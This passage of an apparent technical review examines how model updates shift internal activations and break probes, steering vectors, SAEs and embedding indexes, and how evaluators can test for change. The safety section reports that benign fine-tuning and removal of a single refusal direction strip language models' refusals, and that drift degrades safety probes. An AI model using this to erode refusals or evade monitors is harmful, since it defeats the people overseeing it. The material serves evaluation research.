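Comparing answers on the test set can reveal answers that flipped, but some differences between models appear only on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they retrained models, changing only the random seed. Image classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy differed much more on corrupted images. Models that detect eye disease differed more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data.

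McCoy, Min and Linzen found an even larger gap in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, and accuracy on ordinary pairs was always between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but don't imply each other. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

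Ding, Denain and Steinhardt measured distances between models of this kind. The distances partly tracked accuracy on the misleading pairs, so they would have given some warning, but not enough to identify the failing models reliably.

### Learning a new task at different costs

Fine-tuning methods can also reach the same accuracy on a new task but preserve different amounts of the model's earlier ability. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate answers from another source, or reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised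 fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

The researchers built a small version of the problem to find the reason. A network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. A network that spreads its guesses over all ten labels can become perfectly accurate on even digits by dropping the odd labels, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Supervised training that labels every even digit 0 can make the network just as accurate, but it also trains the network to stop answering 2, 4, 6 or 8, which are still correct.

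The networks also had to remember how to recognise clothes. How much they forgot closely followed the KL divergence between their old and new outputs on the digit task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would mean that a fitted curve explains all the variation. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the new outputs are from the old ones, not on the training method as such.

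The researchers also compared the fine-tuned language models' activations with the original model's on Wikipedia paragraphs, using a form of CKA that includes only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. In this case, comparing activations on unlabelled text would have identified the method that caused more forgetting.

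In the digit experiment, however, the size of the activation change explained only about half of the variation in forgetting. The relation also differed for each training method, a difficulty Tonmoy also found with search models. But the digit experiment used raw distances between activations, which a harmless rotation would increase. The score used for the language models ignores rotation, though Shenfeld and colleagues don't test how well it would predict forgetting across many runs.

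### Confidence and refusals

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration can change even when every answer stays the same. Doubling every logit, for example, leaves the top answer unchanged but raises 70 per cent confidence in a two-way choice to 84 per cent. Doubling the activations that enter the output layer has this effect if that layer has no bias terms. Linear CKA between the original and doubled activations would be exactly 1, but the unnormalised Procrustes distance would be greater than zero.

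Compression affects a model's confidence more on some inputs than on others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 4-bit method lowered language models' confidence in the correct answers, especially where the original model was already unsure. In its own experiments with a compressed text classifier, predictions also flipped more often where the original model was unsure. An average over all inputs would dilute such changes.

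Ordinary benchmarks can also miss changes in what a model refuses to do. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 on ordinary, harmless instruction data, and both models then complied with more harmful requests. A test of mathematics or general knowledge contains no such requests, so a model's score on it could stay the same.

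A general similarity score might miss this change too. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on a single direction in their activations. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests and had little effect on most other tests. One direction among thousands can have very little effect on CKA, which barely changed when Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted most of BERT's smaller components. A high score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses as before. A more relevant check would measure how far the model's activations on harmful requests have moved along the refusal direction.

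### How well does the model learn next?

Two versions can compute exactly the same function and still respond very differently to further training. In the small linear network described earlier, the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1=6$. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to this product and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one small step of gradient descent changes the product by about

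$$\Delta(W_2W_1)\approx-\eta\,g\,(W_1^2+W_2^2).$$

The sum in brackets is 13 for the weights (2, 3) but 360,000 for (600, 0.01). The second network therefore changes about 28,000 times as much in response to the same error, and may become unstable at a learning rate that works for the first. CKA between their hidden layers is 1, because the single hidden unit differs only in scale.

In larger networks, more drift isn't always worse for later learning. In ResNet-18, for example, the penalty on drift hindered new learning. But in the distillation experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, low similarity to the teacher was a useful warning, because the students had lost information about the birds' attributes that a later task might need.

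### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that good performance can hide poor internal organisation. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture shows the network's outputs for all the pixels it can receive, so matching pictures are much stronger evidence that two networks behave the same way than matching test scores are.

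One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants, without a fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. Its picture was effectively identical to the original.

The hidden units were organised very differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network seemed not to represent the symmetry until its output layer. Changing a single weight could make the evolved network's skull open its mouth or wink, but distorted the trained network's skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's representation unified and factored, and the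 trained network's fractured and entangled. They suggest that fractured representations could harm generalisation, creativity and later learning.

Their main evidence is images of each unit's activity and the effects of changing weights, rather than a similarity score. CKA would probably be low for this pair, but it gives the same value whichever network comes first, so it couldn't show which is better organised. Changing the weights is more informative, and it fits the analysis by Braun, Grant and Saxe, in which robustness to weight noise favoured structured representations but the function alone did not.

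One objection is that the trained network may contain features as orderly as the evolved network's, but mixed together by a rotation. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis and found no sign of them. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network's skull image still broke up, while the evolved network's still varied in meaningful ways.

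The argument is weaker for large language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This is a difference in outputs, so a broader test would have caught it. GPT-4 answers both correctly, and Kumar and colleagues say its representation may have become unified or may still be fractured. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, only internal measurements can show whether a representation is fractured. They cite some, including work on a model that learned the board game Othello through many narrow rules for particular positions.

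Later papers qualify the claim about gradient descent. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of task, though only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process with vision-language models in place of human visitors. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its units didn't neatly match features such as an opening mouth, so open-ended search doesn't guarantee a factored representation.

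*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the disagreement in causal terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but respond differently to interventions. Further training is one such intervention, and researchers can test its effects directly on pairs of networks with matching outputs. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) runs this test on the Picbreeder networks and their trained copies, and concludes that the evolved networks' representations resist forgetting. The result is evidence that internal organisation can affect later learning, but these networks are tiny and each draws a single picture, so it is not evidence that internal organisation limits today's language models.

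## Which tools built on activations fail after drift?

Drift can make tools built on a model's activations fail even when every output stays the same. Auditors train classifiers on activations to detect harmful requests, researchers add vectors to them to change behaviour, and search engines store millions of them. When training changes the activations, it can also adjust the model's later layers to match, but it doesn't adjust these outside tools.

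Suppose the four corners of the square in the earlier example, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), represent requests to a model, and the first two requests are harmful. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first coordinate, and its sign classifies all four requests correctly. Rotating the square by 90 degrees leaves linear CKA at 1, and the model's outputs don't change if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. But the four points move to (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so the old probe misclassifies one harmful and one harmless request, and its accuracy falls to chance. Retraining the probe gives weights (0, 1), which classify all four requests correctly again.

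A smaller rotation may not reduce the old probe's accuracy. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the probe outputs $x_1\cos\theta-x_2\sin\theta$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the original coordinates. For these four points, the sign stays correct up to 45 degrees, and just beyond that two of the four answers become wrong.

A constant shift causes a different failure. If training adds 3 to the first coordinate and the next layer's bias cancels it, the old probe classifies every request as harmful. It still gives the harmful requests higher scores, so a new threshold is enough to repair it.

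### Linear probes

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes trained on one model still work on its successors. Tsatsos trained probes on the activations of four base models to separate unsafe from safe prompts, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words.

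The table shows the change in AUC (the area under the ROC curve) and the angle between the base model's and the successor's directions for separating safe from unsafe prompts.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: change | Distilled: angle | Instruction-tuned: change | Instruction-tuned: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
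| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The probes therefore worked about as well as before, although the confidence intervals allow for AUC losses of up to about 0.045. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated about as much as directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length.

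A rotation of 35 degrees can have little effect on an old probe. In a simple model where the two classes form equal round clouds and the direction between them turns by $\theta$, the probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between their average scores. This predicts 82 to 86 per cent for the distilled models, but their old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation available to a newly trained probe, perhaps because part of the rotation lay in directions the old probes ignore.

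The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. AUC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 for the distilled models, so checking only AUC would have missed the extra false alarms.

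*Beyond Fixed Directions* compared the direction that separates reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged about 0.45 over 28 layers and fell to 0.17 near layer 15. Probes trained on the new activations still reached an AUC of 1.00, so the information was still present even though the direction had changed.

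This doesn't show that the old probe would have failed, because the study didn't apply it to the new activations. If the average scores of the two classes were originally six standard deviations apart, the old probe's AUC under the round-cloud model would still be about 0.97 at a cosine of 0.45, but would fall to about 0.77 at 0.17.

The measured rotation may also overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. Two methods of estimating the direction in the same base model gave results with an average cosine similarity of only 0.85, so a cosine below 1 can occur without any training. It is also unclear which model the training started from. The catalogue entry *Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think* (2025) lists the tuned checkpoint as a descendant of Qwen3-0.6B, which Qwen had already post-trained. If the paper's "base" is instead the purely pretrained release, some of the drift comes from Qwen's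 own post-training.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found far smaller changes in models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a direction almost unchanged, and the result for one 0.6-billion-parameter model doesn't show how often it causes a larger change.

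### Steering vectors

A steering vector depends on later layers responding to its direction as they did before. If the relevant direction turns by 35 degrees, adding the old vector moves the activations only 82 per cent as far in the intended direction, and also moves them at right angles to it by 57 per cent of the vector's length. A probe ignores movement at right angles to its weights, but a model's later layers may respond to it. Adding more of the vector restores the intended effect but also increases the movement at right angles.

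*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured how much of a steering vector's benefit survives a change of model. It used vectors trained at every layer to improve mathematical reasoning, and swapped them between related models. Vectors from instruction-tuned models gave the corresponding base models 28 to 38 per cent of the improvement that the base models got from their own vectors. Vectors from two mathematics-tuned models gave 32 and 74 per cent.

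Function vectors transferred better in some models. Researchers extract such a vector from a model's activations while it follows an instruction, then add it to make a model do the same task without the instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) added vectors from post-trained models to their base versions. Accuracy rose substantially in three base models, coming close to what the vectors achieved in the post-trained models. Both studies measured success on the intended task, so they don't show how any off-target part of an added vector affects other behaviour.

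### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by reading the texts that activate them. Each feature works much like a probe, so drift can activate the wrong features, and their sum may no longer reproduce the activation.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on base models and used them in the chat versions. They replaced a middle layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's SAE, and to 1.78 with one trained on the chat model itself. But the base SAE explained only 60.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared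 with 69.2 per cent for the chat SAE, so prediction loss can make transfer look more complete than it is.

These figures exclude tokens with very large activations (fewer than 1 per cent), which the SAEs reconstructed badly. Transfer also failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually different.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent when they switched from ordinary text to chats, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when they switched from the base model to the chat model. Most of the loss came from the change of text, which would also have affected an SAE on an unchanged model.

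Good reconstruction doesn't mean that the same features are active. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens in the typical model. On these tokens, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of active features was 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same in both sets.

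The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reuses existing features in new contexts. But a dictionary of 65,536 directions may instead be rebuilding a moved vector from different features whose old labels no longer fit. Reconstruction error can't show which explanation is right, so anyone who relies on the labels should check what activates the features in the tuned model.

The same problem affects studies that use an SAE to measure drift. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a fixed SAE before and after fine-tuning, and attributes any change in the features to the model because the SAE stayed the same. That is correct, but the change might be a rotation that the later layers undo, in which case the model would still use the same information.

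SAEs can also remain usable through reinforcement learning. *SAEPO* (2026) trained an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and used it throughout reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 features most often active at the start, 94.3 to 97.1 per cent were still among the top 1,000 at the end. This is a weaker test than comparing features token by token, because a feature can be active equally often before and after training but on different tokens.

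### Stored embeddings

A search engine typically encodes its documents once and stores the vectors in an index. It then encodes each query and looks for the document vectors that have the largest inner products with the query vector. If a model update rotates query and document vectors in the same way, the inner products and the ranking stay the same. But if the index still holds the old document vectors, the engine compares rotated queries with unrotated documents, and the ranking can become meaningless.

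Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, used 20,000 unlabelled documents encoded by both models to fit maps that translate the new encoder's queries into the old encoder's space. On text, searches that used a rotation as the map found 95 to 97 per cent of the documents that the new encoder would have found on its own, and searches that used a small neural network found 98 to 99 per cent.

These percentages are surprisingly high. The map is trained to reproduce the old encoder's vectors, so its search results should resemble the old encoder's. If the old encoder's results already agree so closely with the new encoder's, the upgrade changes little. Even without a map, the searches reportedly found 59 to 72 per cent of the right documents, although there is no reason for two separately trained encoders to share coordinates.

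Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that an adapter should be compared with the old model, because a search engine can keep using the old encoder with the old index. They measured the share of relevant documents that appeared in the first ten results, using human relevance judgements rather than the new encoder's own choices. In one upgrade, the old model found 83.4 per cent and the new one 88.1 per cent. A rotation adapter found about 41 per cent, which is 46.8 per cent of the new model's score. The best of five kinds of adapter reached 64 per cent of the new model's score.

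Across 15 pairs of models, an adapter beat the old encoder only for an upgrade within the Qwen3-Embedding family, and by too little to count as an improvement. These results may differ from Vejendla's partly because Vejendla used documents as queries, and a map fitted on documents may work worse on short search queries.

### What does each remedy need?

| Remedy | Data needed | Main cost or limit |
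|---|---|---|
| Reset a probe's threshold | labelled examples run through the new version | doesn't help if the ranking has changed |
| Retrain a probe or recompute a steering vector | labelled examples run through the new version | someone must keep or collect the examples |
| Continue training an old SAE | unlabelled activations from the new version | feature labels may need checking again |
| Fit a rotation | activations of the same inputs from both versions | can't undo stretching or recover lost information |
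| Fit a linear map or small network | usually more such pairs | can overfit; can't recover lost information |
| Backward-compatible training | the old version's embeddings during training | may limit the new version |
| Re-encode stored data | the original documents | one run of the new encoder per document |

Refitting a probe usually takes little work, because the prompts' labels still apply when the activations change. An auditor who kept a few hundred labelled prompts only has to run them through the new version. Training an SAE from scratch takes much more compute, but training can often start from the old weights. Kissane and colleagues adapted the Mistral SAE with 5 million tokens and got reconstruction quality similar to that of the SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Adapting it also solved the problem with very large activations.

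Realignment needs no labels, but it needs the old version or its saved activations. For a layer 4,096 units wide, determining a general linear map takes at least 4,096 pairs of old and new activations, because each pair shows what the map does to only one direction. Once researchers have a map, they can convert the tool instead of every new activation. If row vectors change from $x$ to $xM$, a probe with weights $w$ gives the same scores with the new weights $M^{-1}w$, while a steering vector $v$ becomes $vM$. If training stretches one axis tenfold, the probe's weight on that axis must be divided by ten and the steering vector's entry multiplied by ten. Using the same conversion for both tools is correct for rotations but not for other linear maps.

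A direction can sometimes be transferred to a new model without directly pairing that model with the old one. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a direction by its relation to the activations for a shared set of "anchor" inputs. It averages this description over several source models, then rebuilds the direction in a new one. This requires the new model's activations for the anchors, but no labelled examples of the behaviour.

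Backward-compatible training is meant to prevent the problem by adding a term to the new model's loss that keeps its embeddings close to the old ones, or at least easy to map onto them. It requires control over training, and Vejendla argues that it could make the new model worse at its main task. In the ResNet-18 experiment described earlier, the penalty on drift hindered new learning, which gives some support to this concern.

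Re-encoding removes the mismatch completely, but for hundreds of millions of documents it takes days of computing. An engine can spread out the work by letting the old index nominate candidates for each query, then encoding those documents with the new model and ranking them again. Zhao and colleagues prove that if $m$ queries arrive independently and each has $K$ candidates from $N$ documents, the expected share of documents encoded for these queries is at most

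$$1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^m.$$

With 50 candidates, a million documents and 7,000 queries, the limit is about 30 per cent of the documents. The actual share is lower because popular documents come up repeatedly. In the upgrade described above, this method had encoded 26.4 per cent of the documents by the end of the test queries, and its score was only 0.2 percentage points below the new model's. An operator who wants to retire the old index must still encode the rest.

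### Model stitching

A fitted map can also test whether two versions represent inputs in compatible ways. In model stitching, researchers send an input through the early layers of version A, apply a map $S$, and pass the result to the later layers of version B:

$$\text{output}=B_{\text{late}}\big(S(A_{\text{early}}(x))\big).$$

Researchers freeze both versions and fit only $S$, the map that connects them. They can fit it to reproduce B's activations, which requires paired activations but no labels, or train it to make the final answers correct, which requires labels. In the two-dimensional example, connecting the versions directly would fail, but a rotation would make the stitched model work perfectly.

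In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift) between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. They used the maps to transfer SAEs, probes and steering vectors, and report that the transferred probes and vectors worked nearly as well as the originals. Starting from a transferred SAE could halve the compute needed to train one on the larger model. They conclude that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces.

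If stitching succeeds, version A's early layers contain enough information for B's later layers to do the task, in a form that the map can convert. The two layers may still contain different information. Suppose A's layer has ten units and records only which of ten classes an image belongs to, while B's layer also represents colour, pose and background. A linear map can send each of A's classes to B's average activation for that class. If B's later layers classify those ten averages correctly, the stitched model is as accurate as A without the extra information. The distilled students that could name birds but had lost information about the birds' attributes might pass such a test.

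A more flexible map makes the result even harder to interpret. A deep network used as $S$ could solve much of the task itself, then produce whatever activations make B give the right answer, including ones that B never produces on real inputs. Researchers can limit this by allowing only a rotation or an affine map, and by fitting it to B's activations instead of to the labels. They can also stitch in an untrained version of A as a control. If the untrained version works nearly as well, most of the accuracy comes from the map or B's later layers, and the result is only weak evidence about what A has learned.

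## How can one judge whether a model has changed?

Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy but give different answers. They can also give the same answers from activations that a probe trained on the earlier version no longer decodes correctly. Judging whether a model has changed therefore requires specifying the kind of change. Testing outputs first makes sense because they are easier to compare than activations and each output has a fixed meaning.

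### Decide what has to stay the same

The evaluator should start by choosing among four claims, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy | a buyer who cares about average quality | a loss larger than an agreed margin |
| Same answers | someone who has already checked the old answers | more changed answers than reruns produce |
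| Same function | an auditor who wants to reuse an old safety evaluation | a repeatable difference on any input |
| Same coordinates | the owner of a probe, steering vector or search index | the old tool works worse on the new activations |

A model with rotated layers can satisfy the first three claims and fail the last, even if its CKA with the old version is 1. The reverse can also happen when a layer keeps its coordinates but a later layer responds to them differently.

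The evaluator should also set the margin before the test, for example by deciding that a loss of up to two points is acceptable. Otherwise, they can easily pick a margin that gives the verdict they want.

### Compare outputs item by item

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, a 1947 method for comparing two proportions measured on the same sample. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, and the test compares how many answers flip from right to wrong with how many flip from wrong to right. If the true accuracy hasn't changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With 160 flips among 2,000 questions, 100 losses and 60 gains would lower the measured accuracy by two points. Chance alone would produce 100 or more losses only about once in a thousand such tests.

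The flip rate $p=(b+c)/N$ also determines how precisely the test measures the change in accuracy:

$$\hat\delta=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}.$$

If 8 per cent of items switch between right and wrong, a test of 2,000 items gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 points either way for the change in accuracy. Narrowing the interval to one point either way takes about 3,070 items.

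An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent would calculate an interval of plus or minus 2.2 points at 85 per cent accuracy, and might dismiss a real loss as noise. Kübler and colleagues found a drop of only 0.79 points after compressing parts of the attention computation in Llama-3.1-8B, but its p-value was 0.00002. Some of the drops of up to two points that Dutta and colleagues called negligible may therefore have been real.

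A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two versions are equally accurate, because the test may have been too small. If the true loss is $\delta$, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects it with a probability of about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(1.645-\delta\sqrt{N/p}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a loss of one point, with 2,000 items and 8 per cent flips, this is 47 per cent. The test would miss the loss more often than not.

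To show equivalence, the evaluator needs the whole confidence interval to lie inside the margin. With 2,000 items, the interval fits inside a two-point margin if the observed difference is below about 0.8 points, but it is too wide for a one-point margin. Even with 3,070 items, it would fit inside a one-point margin only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero. If the versions really are equally accurate, the evaluator needs about 8,400 items for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within one point.

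Only flips count in McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They cut the benchmark MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the flips. The shortened test can show that a model got worse, but its score is no longer an estimate of accuracy on the full benchmark.

A claim that a model gives the "same answers" should come with an upper limit on the share of answers that changed, including changes from one wrong answer to another. If none of 2,000 answers changes, the true share could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 in a million requests.

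To support a claim of "same function", the evaluator should also compare output probabilities and add inputs unlike those in the main test, including cases that accuracy doesn't cover, such as requests that may prompt refusals, rare languages and corrupted inputs. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that automates part of this search. It compares two models' responses, proposes differences in plain language and tests them statistically. It can find only differences that appear in responses to its bank of prompts.

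### Measure the noise

A flip rate of 8 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers flip when the model has not changed. The same language model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and even the other requests in its batch, because rounding errors accumulate. Kübler and colleagues note that this happens even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable token. They cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9 per cent under changes that should have had no effect.

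The right noise floor depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw.

| What to repeat | Variation it measures | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same version on other hardware or with other batch sizes | rounding errors | these two copies differ |
| Compare the versions on separate halves of the inputs | choice of inputs | the difference extends to similar inputs |
| Repeat the training with other seeds | randomness in training | the new data or method caused the difference |

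Splitting the inputs into separate halves is safer here than using the bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement. The bootstrap selects some inputs more than once, and the duplicates are each other's nearest neighbours in both versions of the model. This raises neighbourhood overlap and can also raise CKA.

For a fine-tuned model, the new seeds should start from the same checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such "forked" runs, which continue one checkpoint several times while varying a single factor, such as data order. It cites work by Frankle and colleagues in which runs forked early in training could reach quite different solutions, while later forks tended to reach closely connected ones. A noise floor from models trained from scratch would therefore probably be too high for fine-tuning and could hide a real change.

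Often only one copy of each version exists. The evaluator can still establish that the copies differ by rerunning both and splitting the inputs. But this doesn't show that the new data caused the difference, because another training run on the old data might have changed the model just as much. If the old weights are available, the evaluator can partly test this with a few short training runs that start from those weights and use the old data. The variation between seeds of a public model gives only a rough estimate of how much the model would change anyway.

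Shuffling the rows of one representation matrix also needs only one copy of each version. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn this check into a general correction. They shuffle the rows many times, take a high percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold, and rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays 1. If the threshold is 0.30, an original score of 0.65 becomes 0.50.

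This correction gives unrelated representations a score of zero, and two versions of one model will nearly always score far above that. It helps remove bias from a score, but it doesn't show how much two equivalent versions normally differ, so it can't replace reruns.

Gröger and colleagues also show that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score, because some pairs match well by chance. They correct for this by taking the same maximum after each shuffle. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cautions that the threshold can then be set by whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, and that this may explain why a trend in CKA disappeared after the correction. Successive versions of a model normally have the same layers, so the evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing each layer only with the same layer in the other version.

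### Compare each layer before and after realignment

No single score can distinguish a rotation from a loss of information, so the evaluator needs several measures, each ignoring different transformations. A reasonable set is per-example cosine, normalised Procrustes similarity, debiased CKA and neighbourhood overlap. The evaluator should calculate all of them at every layer, on the same inputs and tokens, and compare each with its own noise floor.

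The next step is to fit a rotation from the old activations to the new ones, then general linear maps from old to new and from new to old. If cosine similarity is low before the rotation but high after it, the representation rotated. If only a general linear map fits well, some directions were also stretched or mixed. If the new activations predict the old ones but not the reverse, the new version probably kept the old information and added something.

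These maps need to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit them, because a general linear map can fit even unrelated versions of a model perfectly when there are no more inputs than units.

The first layer where the similarity scores fall by more than the noise floor shows roughly where the change began. Later layers may have low scores only because the residual stream carries the change forward. To check, the evaluator can feed the same activations, taken from one version, into both versions' copies of a later layer and see whether the outputs differ.

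### Find what moved

Simple checks should come first. Ranking the inputs by how far their representations moved can show whether one group accounts for most of the drift, and averaging the change in representation over all inputs can reveal a shift they share.

If the change is more complicated, a crosscoder may help to describe it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two versions at once. For each input $x$, it calculates one set of feature activations $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct both versions' activations:

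$$\tilde h^{A}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{A}+b^{A},\qquad \tilde h^{B}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{B}+b^{B}.$$

Each feature $j$ therefore has one direction in version A, $d_j^{A}$, and another in version B, $d_j^{B}$. If $d_j^{A}$ is near zero and $d_j^{B}$ is long, the feature looks exclusive to B, and researchers have interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It found that, in one common kind of crosscoder, most of the features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were artefacts. The original training method penalises the length of every direction, so it can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model even if the feature is weakly present there. The crosscoder can also use other features to reconstruct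 the same concept in the base model, which makes the concept seem to be missing there.

Minder and colleagues detect such errors by finding the multiple of a feature that best fits each model's activations, $\beta_j^{A}$ for model A and $\beta_j^{B}$ for model B. The ratio $\beta_j^{A}/\beta_j^{B}$ is near 0 for a feature specific to B and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed a version of this test. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch and has no length penalty, largely avoided these errors.

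Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can also rotate the direction of an existing feature, and current methods can't distinguish this from a new feature. Dictionary size can create artefacts too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which researchers knew which features the two models shared. The crosscoder produced a difference between shared and exclusive features when it had 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

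Crosscoders can also miss the most important change, because narrow fine-tuning, for instance on a few false facts, may alter behaviour through small activation changes that contribute little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a loss term that trains the non-shared features to reconstruct the difference between the two versions. In ten deliberately altered models, this method found features that controlled the new behaviour, while earlier crosscoders didn't find any with a comparable effect. But it only matched a method that interprets activation differences without a dictionary, so a crosscoder isn't always worth training. *Diff Mining* (2026) proposes an alternative that takes less compute and looks for tokens whose logits differ between two models on ordinary text.

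### Test whether the change matters

A measured difference between two versions of a model may have no effect on outputs, so the evaluator should test whether it does. They can remove a feature from the new version to see whether the new behaviour disappears, or add it to the old version to see whether the behaviour appears. The test also needs a random change of the same size as a control, because any large disturbance can alter a model's answers.

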